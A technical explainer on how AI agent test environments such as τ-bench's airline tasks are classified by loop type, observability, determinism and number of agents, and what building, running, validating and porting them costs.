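# Classifying agent test environments for reuse: loop type, observability, determinism, number of agents, and what they cost

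## Agent test environments and what it means to reuse one

An AI agent is a language model combined with control software that lets it take actions such as calling tools, editing files, clicking through websites and writing to people. Researchers test agents by giving them tasks in an environment, which is a system that the agent can act on and change. The environment may be a copy of a shopping website, a Linux terminal, a game, or a company database with a simulated customer. Building an environment takes much more work than writing a list of exam questions, so researchers want to use each one many times. How easily they can do so depends partly on attributes such as how much of the environment's state the agent sees and whether the same action always has the same effect.

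The running example is an airline's customer-service agent that has to change a booking in a database. It is based on the airline tasks in *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a set of customer-service tests that other groups have since rerun, repaired, moved and extended.

### One episode, from reset to score

An episode is one attempt by one agent at one task. It starts with a reset, which loads a fresh copy of the airline's database with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives the airline's written policy and descriptions of 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer. It gets an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is, what she wants and what she prefers. In this case she wants to move her trip to the next morning and pay with the card on file.

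The agent's first observation is the customer's opening message. Its next action can be a tool call or a message to the customer. It might ask for the reservation number, and the customer's answer becomes the next observation. It looks up the reservation with one tool and searches for flights with another, and neither call changes the database. It describes the new flight and its price, and the customer agrees. Finally, it calls the tool that updates a reservation's flights, which changes the state of the environment so that every later look-up will show the new flight.

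The episode ends when the simulated customer emits a stop marker or the agent has taken 30 actions. It is then scored as $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$. The factor $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one that the test's designers specified in advance, and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed, such as a price, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore 0 if the agent books the wrong flight, changes a second booking by mistake or leaves out a needed figure.

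This rule is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 after breaking the policy by changing the booking without first asking the customer to confirm.

### What the environment adds, and what to call the parts

A question-and-answer test needs a prompt, a response and a way to grade the response. The airline test also has a state that persists between the agent's steps, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The agent has to find information that a written question would have included. The score can depend on what happened rather than on what the agent says happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic's engineers, uses flight booking as an example. An agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

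A real airline would supply all this too. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual reasons for building a substitute: real interaction is costly, can do harm and exposes private data, and the real world can't be reset to run the same test again.

In the airline test, the environment is the database, the tools and the simulated customer. The benchmark is that environment plus a fixed set of 50 airline tasks and the scoring rule. The scaffold is whatever turns a bare language model into an agent (prompts, a loop that passes tool results back, perhaps a memory). The harness is the software that starts the environment, runs the agent in it and records the results. The verifier checks whether the agent did the task. In the airline test, it is a short program that compares databases and searches for strings.

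"Harness" is the most confusing term, because it can mean either the testing software or the scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces it to software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-ins that run a piece of code under controlled conditions. Anthropic calls the testing software an "evaluation harness" and the scaffold an "agent harness", but other writers just say "harness". *AgentCompass* (2026), a system for running evaluations, pairs each benchmark with "harnesses" such as OpenHands, which are scaffolds. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the choice of model moves scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. They are comparing scaffolds, so their result doesn't show whether two pieces of testing software would give the same score.

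### The formal model

Researchers usually describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" that the agent does not see the state itself. Li and colleagues write it as a tuple:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma \rangle$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the airline test |
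|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states | contents of the database, plus the customer's instruction and the conversation so far |
| $A$ | the possible actions | any call to one of the 13 tools, any message to the customer |
| $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | transition function: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | program code for tool calls, a language model for the customer's replies |
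| $R(s, a)$ | the reward for an action | 0 until the episode ends, then 0 or 1 |
| $\Omega$ and $O(o \mid s, a)$ | the possible observations, and the probability of each | what the tools return and what the customer writes |
| $\gamma$ | a discount on later rewards | no role, since an episode has at most 30 actions and one reward |

The transition function is worth writing out, because it has two quite different halves. Split the state into a database part and a customer part, $s = (s_{db}, s_{user})$. A tool call runs a fixed Python function $T$ on the database and leaves the customer part alone, since the customer cannot see the agent's tool calls:

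$$P(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \quad \text{if } s' = (T(s_{db}, a),\ s_{user}), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A message leaves the database alone. The customer model draws a reply $u$ at random, and message and reply join the conversation:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = p_{LM}(u \mid s_{user}, a) \quad \text{for } s' = (s_{db},\ s_{user} + a + u).$$

The same tool call on the same database therefore always has the same effect, while the same customer may answer the same question differently on every run.

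The agent's side of the model is a policy (in the mathematical sense, unrelated to the airline's rulebook). Because the agent cannot see the state, its policy acts on the history, meaning everything it has observed, done and received as reward so far:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t)$$

An agent that knew only the customer's latest message couldn't respond sensibly if that message were "Yes, go ahead". A test evaluates the language model and its scaffold together, because the scaffold determines how much of the history reaches the model and what happens to the model's output. Li and colleagues identify the policy with the model's parameters, which is a little too narrow for testing. When the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, the agent's expected reward is its probability of success, and averaging over the 50 tasks gives the benchmark's main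 score.

The tuple does not specify where an episode begins. *EnvHarness* (2026), which adapts existing environments for training agents, adds an initial state $s_0$. This matters for reuse because a reset is a return to $s_0$, and two agents that start from different databases have not taken the same test.

### Three kinds of reuse

The simplest kind of reuse is to run a new model in the same environment. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the 50 airline tasks with 14 language models and a single scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of them for \$180.49, and DeepSeek V3 solved 18% for \$10.73. This required no new tasks or tools. But the comparison holds only while the environment stays the same, and popular environments tend to change as people fix them.

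A second kind of reuse, porting, moves the environment into a different harness. The tasks should stay the same, but most of what surrounds them may need rewriting. *UniACE* (2026), a framework that gathers several agent benchmarks, turns each τ-bench task into a structured record of the customer's goal, the reference actions and the scoring targets. It stores the databases as local files, and its sandbox replays the reference actions to compute the correct final database. Once an environment has been ported, others can use it with little effort. For example, Harbor's *tau3-bench* packages 375 tasks from a later version of the benchmark, including airline tasks, so that a single command runs them.

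Ports can also fail without any visible error. Shi and colleagues examined by hand four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark in which events happen while the agent works. In all four, the ported version never triggered the events that the verifier was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. From the scores alone, these tasks would have looked very hard.

The third kind adapts an environment to a new question. The airline test measures whether an agent can follow rules and use tools while talking to a customer. *τ²-Bench* (2025) adds phone support, where the customer also has tools (switching airplane mode on or off, for example), to test whether an agent can guide somebody else's actions. Because both parties can act on the state, the plain POMDP no longer fits, and *τ²-Bench* uses a decentralised version with two players. *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company where τ-bench began,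 adds spoken conversations and a set of banking tasks in which the agent must search 698 documents. *J-tau* (2026) adapts the benchmark to Japanese. An earlier extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which, according to *J-tau*, degraded the data and made the conversations unnatural.

Adaptations vary in how much of the original environment they keep. *EnvHarness* is among those that keep the most, because its add-on components change only what passes between agent and environment, for instance to lengthen a task or isolate one skill, and leave the underlying simulator and its verifier unchanged. Adding a new language or a spoken customer changes much more of the original. In either case, the new scores measure something different from the original ones, so it would be a mistake to compare them as if they came from the same test.

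### Four kinds of cost

Building covers the work of making the environment and its tasks. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues designed the database layout, tools and policy by hand, then used GPT-4 to help write code that filled the databases. They also wrote the tasks by hand. The hard part was making sure that each customer instruction allowed only one correct final database. If the instruction leaves out how the customer wants to pay, she may choose differently from run to run, and comparing the final database with the correct one becomes meaningless.

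Running costs cover the model usage, computing and time needed for each episode. On τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, a GPT-4o agent cost \$0.38 per task and the GPT-4 model simulating the customer cost another \$0.23, or about 38% of the total. At those prices, one pass over the 115 retail tasks comes to about \$70. The τ-bench paper gives about \$200 for one trial per task, which fits three passes better. Costs grow with the number of models and benchmarks compared. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, puts a recent large sweep at roughly \$40,000.

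Validating means checking that the environment and its verifier measure what they should. To validate their retail tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each one more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task it rarely or never solved. They later read through 40 failed runs by GPT-4o and found that 4 had still failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction.

The airline tasks fared worse. The cleaned version on Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the original 50. In some of the rejected tasks, the answer key has the wrong passenger details or requires a cancellation that the policy forbids. Others refer to dates already past. The 2025 leaderboard scores given earlier are based on all 50 tasks. Sierra has since incorporated many outside corrections, though *J-tau* reported in October 2026 that invalid tasks remained in τ-bench after revision. Stronger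 agents also expose new faults. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

The fourth cost is porting, which consists of the rewriting described above and the work of showing that the port is faithful to the original. Shi and colleagues ran the original and ported versions of each benchmark several times with the same agent and model, then compared the scores. They call this a parity experiment. Each port also went through one automated and two human rounds of review, which produced more than 10,000 comments across all the ports.

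Testing a new model in an existing environment adds only the running cost if the earlier validation was sound, which is a big assumption given the airline tasks. Porting the environment adds the cost of the port and requires some new validation. Adapting it to a new question means repeating part of the building work and most of the validation, because the old verifier may not suit the new question.

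### How many benchmarks there are

These costs matter more as environments multiply. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, March 2026), a proposal for a common interface to agent benchmarks, counted over 300 benchmarks and forecast that the number would double by the end of the year. The September 2026 figure from Shi and colleagues is more than 200 since 2024, but it covers a shorter period and perhaps a narrower class of tests, so it neither confirms nor rules out the doubling.

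Counts of single environments are much higher but less strict. The company Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments, many of them meant for training. Its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 contributions in two months, and its undated *Own Your Intelligence* page advertises over 2,500 environments.

Many of the 300 benchmarks remain largely unknown because they are too difficult to set up, according to Lacoste and colleagues. A researcher who wants to test an agent on five benchmarks often has to write five connectors, and often has to rewrite them after switching to another evaluation framework. Shi and colleagues' harness supports 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting each agent to each benchmark separately would take at least 1,760 connectors, compared with about 102 if every agent and every benchmark connects once to a shared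 format.

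## The attributes of an environment, defined one by one

Li and colleagues sort agent environments by eight attributes, most of them much older than language models. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, uses observability, determinism, the number of agents and discreteness to compare tasks such as chess, poker and driving a taxi. The older definitions are a useful check on the newer ones because the two sets differ in a few places that matter for reuse.

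In terms of the POMDP tuple, observability depends on what the agent receives ($\Omega$ and $O$), determinism on the transition function $P$, and the number of agents on whose actions enter $P$. No part of the tuple corresponds to loop type or to whether a test is offline or online. The airline test as published is closed-loop, online and partially observable, with a deterministic database and a stochastic customer. Changing one attribute at a time shows the effect of each.

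### Open loop or closed loop

In a closed loop, the agent chooses each action after seeing the results of the earlier ones, so its policy depends on the growing history, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. In an open loop, it receives one observation $o_0$ and commits to all its actions at once. Li and colleagues write the open-loop policy as $\pi(a_t \mid o_0)$. Read literally, that formula has an agent pick its third action at random without regard to its first two. It is safer to write a plan as one choice of a whole sequence:

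$$\pi(a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1} \mid o_0)$$

In an open-loop airline test, the customer would put everything in her first message (name, reservation number, new date, card), and the agent would write out its full list of tool calls before the harness ran any of them. But the call that changes the booking needs a flight number, which the agent doesn't have until the search has run. The designer could include the timetable in the first message, or let the plan contain a placeholder, such as "the cheapest flight found in step 2", for the harness to fill in. The test would still be open-loop with the placeholder, since the agent never sees the search results and can't revise its plan if there are none.

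TaskBench is open-loop. Roughly speaking, a model turns a user's instruction into a graph of tool calls and gets no feedback from running them. TaskLAMA is also open-loop, and has a model break a complex goal into a graph of steps. Terminal-Bench is closed-loop, because the agent types commands into a real terminal and reads the output of each before typing the next. Mobile-Bench is also closed-loop, because the agent operates phone apps and sees how the screen changes.

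### Offline or online

In an online test, the agent acts on a running environment, which works out the consequences of whatever the agent did. In an offline test there is only a set of recorded trajectories, made by people or by strong models. At each step the agent receives the recorded history $h_t^*$ and proposes one action, and the tester compares it with the recorded action $a_t^*$. A common score is the share of steps that match:

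$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[a_t = a_t^*], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t^*)$$

For an offline airline test, the designers could record an experienced employee rebooking the trip, then show the agent the transcript up to each step and ask what it would do next. If the employee looked up the reservation before searching for flights, an agent that searches first loses a point, although both orders lead to the same booking. The method can also be too lenient. An agent that picks the wrong flight at step five is shown the employee's correct choice at step six, so it loses credit for one step instead of failing the whole task.

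Mind2Web and AndroidControl are offline tests. Mind2Web is built from saved snapshots of real websites, and AndroidControl from saved snapshots of phone apps. WebArena and EmbodiedBench are online. WebArena consists of working websites that respond to the agent's actions, and EmbodiedBench uses simulated 3D scenes.

In an offline test, the agent gets a new observation at every step, so the test is not open-loop, but those observations follow from somebody else's actions. The two terms are easy to confuse because other writers use them differently. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, call reasoning "offline" if the agent does it before it has to act. That definition covers open-loop agents, but also an agent that works out in advance what to do in every possible state and then looks up the right action as it goes along.

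### Full or partial observability

An environment is fully observable if each observation is the complete state, $o_t = s_t$. The agent can then act on the current state alone, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and has no use for the history. In a partially observable environment, the observation is a draw from $O(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ that may be noisy or leave things out. The agent has to infer the rest. One way of doing so is to keep a belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given everything so far:

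$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Suppose two airline customers open with the same sentence, asking to move a trip to the next morning, but one of them holds a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy doesn't let the agent change that ticket, so the agent should offer to cancel and rebook instead. The agent has received the same observation from both customers but should act differently. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) make the general point in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that an agent that knows the best action for every state can't use that knowledge if it can't tell which state it is in. Here the agent should look up the reservation before promising anything.

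The test would be fully observable only if it printed the entire database and the customer's secret instruction after every action. The database holds 2,000 reservations, so nearly all of that output would be useless. Russell and Norvig define a weaker, more practical standard, calling an environment effectively fully observable if the agent can see everything relevant to its choice of action. For this customer, that would be her reservation, her stored cards, the next morning's flights and her instruction.

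Which information is relevant depends on what the test rewards, so the same database can be effectively fully observable for one task and only partially observable for another. It therefore helps to separate the environment from the task. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assigns the states, actions and transitions to the environment, and the reward, starting state, discount and stopping rule to the task.

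GVGAI-LLM, a collection of simple games, is fully observable because the agent receives the game's status and rules as text at every step. Baba Is AI, a grid puzzle in which the agent can rearrange the words that make up the rules, is also fully observable. WebArena is partially observable because the agent sees only the tab in focus or a limited part of the page. EmbodiedBench is also partially observable because the agent sees only a first-person view of the scene.

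### Deterministic or nondeterministic

An environment is deterministic if each action in each state leads to exactly one next state $s'$, so that $P(s' \mid s, a) = 1$. Otherwise, the next state is drawn from a distribution, and the same action in the same state can lead to different next states on different runs. For determinism, Li and colleagues also require the reward to be fixed for each state and action.

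The simplest way to make the airline test deterministic is to remove the simulated customer and write her whole request into the task. The agent keeps its tools. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, has 42 environments of this kind with a total of 541 tools, including tools for flights and travel. Each tool's output depends only on its inputs and the environment's state. If the same agent behaves differently on two runs of the same task, the difference must come from random sampling in the agent's language model.

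The designers could make the airline test more random by letting other passengers buy seats during the conversation, with some probability at each step. The same booking call would then sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

GameTraversalBenchmark, where the agent crosses a two-dimensional map, is deterministic. So is VSP, a set of mazes and block-moving puzzles. Frozen Lake is nondeterministic on its slippery setting, because the agent may try to step in one direction and slide in another. Li and colleagues also list WebVoyager as nondeterministic, where the agent uses live websites that change and show pop-up windows.

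### One agent or several

In a single-agent environment, the next state depends on the actions of one decision-maker. With $N$ agents it depends on a joint action, with one component from each agent:

$$P(s' \mid s, a^1, \ldots, a^N), \qquad a^i \sim \pi^i$$

Each agent $i$ has its own policy and may have its own reward, so the agents can be partners, rivals or something in between. The airline test, for example, could add a second booking agent that works on the same database for a different customer. If both customers want the last seat on the morning flight, the result of one agent's booking call depends on whether the other agent has already booked it.

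SWE-bench and ScienceWorld are single-agent environments. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes reported problems in real software projects, and in ScienceWorld, an agent carries out school science experiments described in text. Collab-Overcooked and AvalonBench are multi-agent environments. In Collab-Overcooked, cooks with different ingredients and information have to talk and pass things to each other. In AvalonBench, players with secret roles try to help or sabotage a group's missions.

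Splitting one agent's job among several agents doesn't make the environment multi-agent. Suppose three language models share the airline agent's job, with one searching for flights, another checking the policy, and the third writing to the customer. The database still receives a single stream of calls, and the customer still gets one set of messages. The environment is therefore unchanged, although the system being tested is now multi-agent.

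### Action spaces, modalities and simulators

Actions are discrete if they form a countable list, as in WebShop (searches and button clicks) and ALFWorld (text commands for household chores). They are continuous if each action is a vector of real numbers, as in RoboFactory (the joints of robot arms) and Scenario Dreamer (steering and acceleration). Text actions fit this division badly. Luo and colleagues treat them as a separate, non-standard type, while Li and colleagues label τ-bench "mixed" and τ²-Bench "discrete", although both contain the airline tasks. An environment is unimodal if its observations come in one form, such as the text in API-Bank and AppWorld, and multimodal if they combine several, as in VisualWebArena (text and images) and AgentStudio (text, images and video). The airline test would become multimodal if customers could send photographs of their passports. A symbolic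 environment computes its next state with ordinary code, as EnvScaler and Agent World Model do, and a neural one uses a trained model to predict it. WebDreamer and WebEvolver use language models to predict what a web page will look like after a click. The airline test combines the two, since ordinary code runs the database and a language model plays the customer. If a language model ran the database too, a booking confirmed three steps earlier might disappear.

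### Facts about the test rather than the environment

Of the eight attributes, loop type is the least satisfactory for describing environments, because its definition is about the policy. The same Terminal-Bench container can test an agent that reads every result or one that submits a single long script without reading any results. This problem appears in the examples from Li and colleagues, whose three open-loop "environments" include HuggingGPT, a language-model agent that plans a series of tasks from a user's request. WebWalker is one of their closed-loop examples because of how its agent explores and criticises its own progress.

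The environment and the rules of the test determine whether an agent can get feedback while it works. If the harness accepts only one submission, or the environment returns nothing until the end, every agent has to work open-loop. If observations arrive after each action, an agent can use them or ignore them. A catalogue of environments can therefore list whether feedback is available, and whether an agent uses it belongs in the description of that agent.

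The label "offline" describes a test too. An offline "environment" is a set of recordings with no working transition function, so the agent can't change anything in it. Anyone with a running environment can reuse it to make an offline test by recording some episodes, but they can't rebuild the environment from the recordings alone, because the recordings don't show what would have happened after actions that nobody took.

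Li and colleagues don't always follow their own definitions when they label environments. They define an online environment as one that returns an observation after each action, yet they label TaskLAMA as online while describing it as having no feedback. A harness could score an open-loop agent online, in another sense of the word, by running the agent's finished plan in a live copy of the airline's database. But TaskLAMA, as they describe it, only has a model produce a graph.

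### Three meanings of "nondeterministic"

Li and colleagues also count an environment as nondeterministic if its transition function is too hard to obtain or model. They classify BrowseComp, in which agents hunt for obscure facts on the open web, as nondeterministic under this practical rule. The rule depends on what the tester knows rather than how the web behaves, so the label applies even though a page loaded twice within a minute may well be identical both times.

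Russell and Norvig call an environment "unknown" if the agent or its designer doesn't know the rules, though they note that this isn't strictly a property of the environment. They call it "stochastic" if outcomes have probabilities, and reserve "nondeterministic" for a model that lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities. The textbook does give Li and colleagues some support, since it accepts that most real situations are too complex to track and have to be treated as stochastic in practice.

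That is a reasonable shortcut for an agent deciding what to click next, but it works less well for someone deciding whether to reuse a test. On Frozen Lake, every run draws from the same distribution, so the average score settles down as the runs add up. The web changes over months, so an average over this week's runs may be a poor guide to next year's, however many there are. The two environments differ in stationarity, which Maisonhaute and colleagues define as transition and reward functions that stay the same over time. A live website can be perfectly predictable from one minute to the next and still be non-stationary. Calling both environments "nondeterministic" obscures this difference, because more runs make the average a reliable guide to later results on Frozen Lake but not on the web.

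Russell and Norvig also classify environments as static or dynamic, an attribute with no counterpart among the eight. An environment is dynamic if it can change while the agent is deliberating, and static otherwise. The published airline test is static, so an agent that thinks for ten minutes finds the same seats available as one that answers at once. If seats sold out in real time, a slow agent would do worse than a fast one with the same judgement, and the speed of the tester's computers would affect the score.

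### Three correct descriptions of one airline test

Even without such practical shortcuts, determinism depends on what the modeller counts as part of the state and who counts as an agent.

Take hidden state first. Suppose that an agent tries to charge a fare to a credit card without opening the customer's profile. The tool rejects any card that isn't in the profile, so the call succeeds for some customers and returns an error for others. Every one of these results follows from the database with certainty, but they look random to the agent. If $T$ is the deterministic transition and each state $s'$ produces one observation $o(s')$, the agent should expect observation $o'$ with probability

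$$\Pr(o' \mid h, a) = \sum_{s \,:\, o(T(s,a)) = o'} b(s)$$

This sums the agent's belief over all the states that would produce $o'$. If a quarter of the customers who fit the conversation so far have no card on file, the agent should expect an error a quarter of the time, even though nothing in the environment is random.

The trick also works in reverse. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, show that any POMDP has an equivalent in which all transitions are deterministic. They start by writing the simulator as a function $g(s, a, p)$ that takes a random number $p$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input. If a customer accepts an offer with probability 1/3, for instance, $g$ returns "yes" when $p \le 1/3$ and "no" otherwise. They then draw the whole list of random numbers before the episode begins and make it part of the state. Each step uses up one number:

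$$(s, p_1, p_2, p_3, \ldots) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} (g(s, a, p_1),\ p_2, p_3, \ldots)$$

All the randomness is now in the starting state, which the agent can't fully see, and every policy has the same expected reward as before. Card games are commonly set up this way. In poker, the order of the deck is fixed once the dealer has shuffled, and the players don't know it, although Russell and Norvig classify the game as stochastic.

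This is the theory behind fixing a random seed. It also gives a practical way to divide the environments that Li and colleagues call nondeterministic, by whether the tester can supply the random numbers. Ng and Jordan point out that most simulators written as computer programs allow this, whereas a physical system usually doesn't. The tester can supply the numbers in Frozen Lake but not on the open web. If a language model played the customer, the tester could supply them when running the model, but perhaps not when another company ran it. Even where the tester can supply the numbers, a fixed list of them reproduces an episode only if the agent repeats its actions. If two agents word their first message differently, the same numbers can select different replies from the customer.

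Counting the agents in an environment requires deciding whether a simulated customer is one. Li and colleagues label τ-bench single-agent and τ²-Bench multi-agent, presumably because customers in the later version have tools. But only the customers in its phone-support tasks have them, and those in its airline tasks can do no more than the customers in τ-bench. Russell and Norvig ask whether something's behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal whose success depends on what the other party does. A customer who wants her flight changed fits that description well, so by their test even the τ-bench customer is an agent. Poole and Mackworth leave the choice to the modeller. They say that other agents can be treated as part of nature, but that this is reasonable only if they won't change what they do in response to the agent, and a simulated customer responds to nearly everything the agent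 writes.

The answer affects the label for determinism as well, because Russell and Norvig ignore uncertainty that comes purely from other agents' choices. In their scheme chess is deterministic, even though neither player can predict the other. If the customer is an agent, her random reply is her own action, and all the environment does is add it to the conversation. The same piece of software therefore has at least three correct descriptions:

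| The customer as... | Number of agents | Transitions | What the tested agent can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of the environment | one | random | the database and her instruction |
| a second agent | two | deterministic | the database, her instruction and her policy |
| a program with its random numbers drawn in advance | one | deterministic | the database, her instruction and the list of numbers |

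An agent would have the same chance of success under all three. So two catalogues could list different values for both determinism and the number of agents, and both could still be correct about how the test works.

There is one more complication when the others count as agents. From the point of view of agent $i$, their policies become part of the effective transition function. Writing $a^{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else, and letting their policies depend on the state for simplicity:

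$$P^i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

If $\pi^{-i}$ changes, so does $P^i$, even though the rules in $P$ stay the same. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes this as a moving target because each agent is trying to adapt to others who are also adapting, so the environment seems unstable to all of them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can therefore shift even when neither its own policy nor the environment has changed.

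Both works are about agents that learn during training, but this also matters in tests where no agent is learning. If the testers replace the model that plays the airline's customer with a newer one, the agent faces a different effective environment even though the database, tools and tasks stay the same. A catalogue entry for such a test should therefore name the customer model and its version, whether or not the entry counts the customer as an agent.

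### Which attributes constrain one another

Of all the attributes, loop type depends most on the others. A closed-loop agent can always ignore what it sees, so the best possible closed-loop agent does at least as well as the best open-loop one. The two do equally well if the environment is fully observable and deterministic, its rules are known, and no other agent can interfere. The agent can then compute every later state from the first one, so it learns nothing new by observing them. The lecture slides *Search with uncertainty* use Russell and Norvig's example of a vacuum cleaner in a world with two squares. If the vacuum cleaner knows where it is and where the dirt is, it can follow the plan "suck, right, suck" without observing anything along the way. If transitions are random, it needs a conditional plan, which specifies what to do for each possible observation.

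Suppose half of an airline's customers want the morning flight and half want the noon flight, and the first message doesn't say which. An open-loop agent has to guess and succeeds at most half the time, while a closed-loop agent can ask. Partial observability alone creates this gap, whether or not anything is random. In a fully observable, deterministic environment, the two kinds of agent are equal only if they are ideal. A real language model may miscalculate the effect of its own plan, and feedback lets it notice the mistake.

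An open loop also reduces observability to whether the first observation reveals everything relevant about the starting state, because later observations can't affect the agent's actions. Li and colleagues label all three of their open-loop examples as completely observable, but open-loop environments aren't always so. An open-loop airline test without a timetable would be partially observable, and the agent would have no way to find out more.

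Offline testing makes it hard to tell whether the original environment was deterministic and how many agents it had. A recording normally contains one outcome for each step, so a test made from it behaves deterministically even if the original system was random. Any other agents in the recording repeat the same words no matter what the tested agent proposes. Offline testing preserves observability better. Mind2Web's saved pages, for example, still show the agent only part of the website's state.

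Redescribing a test can trade observability, determinism and the number of agents against one another, but any value of one can occur with any value of another. Russell and Norvig classify ten tasks, and all six of the partially observable ones are also stochastic, but *AgentAbstain* is partially observable and deterministic. Its tools are deterministic, but the agent has to use them to find things out, and 246 of the 541 tools only look things up. Chess is fully observable and deterministic with two players, and backgammon differs only in its dice, which make it stochastic.

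When an environment has more than one agent, though, its observability has to be described for each agent. In the phone-support tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the agent can look up the customer's account and the customer can check the status of her phone, but each has to ask the other for the rest. The number of agents can also change while the tasks stay the same. The benchmark has a mode with no customer, in which the agent gets both sets of tools.

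The type of action space is nearly independent of the other attributes. Li and colleagues' tables include both discrete environments (Baba Is AI and WebShop) and continuous ones (the robot-arm simulator panda-gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive) at each level of observability. Modality is slightly less independent, because a screenshot may show only part of a web page that a text version would include in full, so switching between them can also change observability. Neural simulators tend to be nondeterministic because they usually sample their output, but fixing the random numbers makes them deterministic. Coded simulators can also be random, as Frozen Lake is.

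## Published taxonomies and what they find when they classify environments

Most of the attributes defined above go back to Russell and Norvig's textbook. Their full list has seven properties: how much the agent can observe, how many agents there are, whether outcomes are certain, whether the world changes while the agent thinks, whether actions are discrete, whether the rules are known, and whether the task is episodic or sequential. The last of these hasn't come up yet. In an episodic task, such as picking faulty parts off a conveyor belt, each decision stands alone. In a sequential task, such as rebooking a flight, an early choice affects the later ones. (So an "episode" in the textbook is a single decision, whereas an episode of an agent test is usually a long run of connected ones.)

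Russell and Norvig use their list of environment properties to work out what kind of agent a task calls for. For instance, an agent that can't see everything needs a memory, and one with an opponent may do better by being unpredictable. Recent surveys instead sort existing benchmarks for people who want to choose one or find out what is missing, so they use different axes.

### What each scheme sorts

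Li and colleagues keep four of the seven properties (observability, number of agents, determinism and discreteness) and add four of their own: loop type, whether the environment is offline or online, the form of the observations, and whether ordinary code or a neural network computes the next state. They also divide environments into eight domains: graphical interfaces, deep research (searching for information and writing it up), embodied tasks in 3D worlds, games, tools, code, specialist fields such as medicine and finance, and collections that cross domains.

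Luo and colleagues cover all of reinforcement learning, from Atari games and robot simulators to web agents. Their seven axes don't include loop type or determinism, and three have no counterpart among the eight attributes. The first is the application domain, which Li and colleagues classify separately, using eight domains. The second is the reward, which can arrive at every step or only at the end, and can come from a program or from human preferences. These differences matter a great deal in training, where frequent rewards make learning easier, but less in a test that only needs a final score. The third is the capability a task demands, such as planning, memory or deduction.

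Other surveys mostly do not cover the mechanics of the environment. *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) groups benchmarks into those for basic capabilities (planning, tool use, self-reflection, memory), those for applications (web, software, science, conversation) and those for generalist agents. It also lists evaluation frameworks. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmarks by kind of environment and by capability, to help developers of new agents choose a benchmark. It also ranks web benchmarks by realism, from toy pages through copies of websites to the real web.

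*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) has the narrowest scheme, but also the most detailed about what passes between agent and environment. It classifies 87 agents and 33 datasets for tasks on websites, Android phones and personal computers. It distinguishes three types of observation: images of the screen, text descriptions of the screen such as a page's HTML, and indirect information such as the contents of a file. It also lists four types of action: mouse, touch and keyboard input; commands aimed at a named button or field; ready-made commands such as "send email"; and program code. The same website can support several combinations of observation and action types, so a catalogue should record them as settings rather than as fixed properties of the website.

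The table shows the main axes of each scheme. "Text only" means Li and colleagues define the attribute and give examples, but leave it out of the tables where they classify individual environments.

| Axis | Russell and Norvig | Li and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Yehudai and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Sager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop type | – | text only | – | – | – | – |
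| Offline or online | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Observability | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Determinism | yes | text only | – | – | – | – |
| Number of agents | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Static or dynamic | yes | – | – | – | – | discussed |
| Episodic or sequential | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Known or unknown rules | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Type of action | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
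| Form of observations | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Code or neural simulator | – | text only | – | – | – | – |
| Reward | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Domain | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Capability needed | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |

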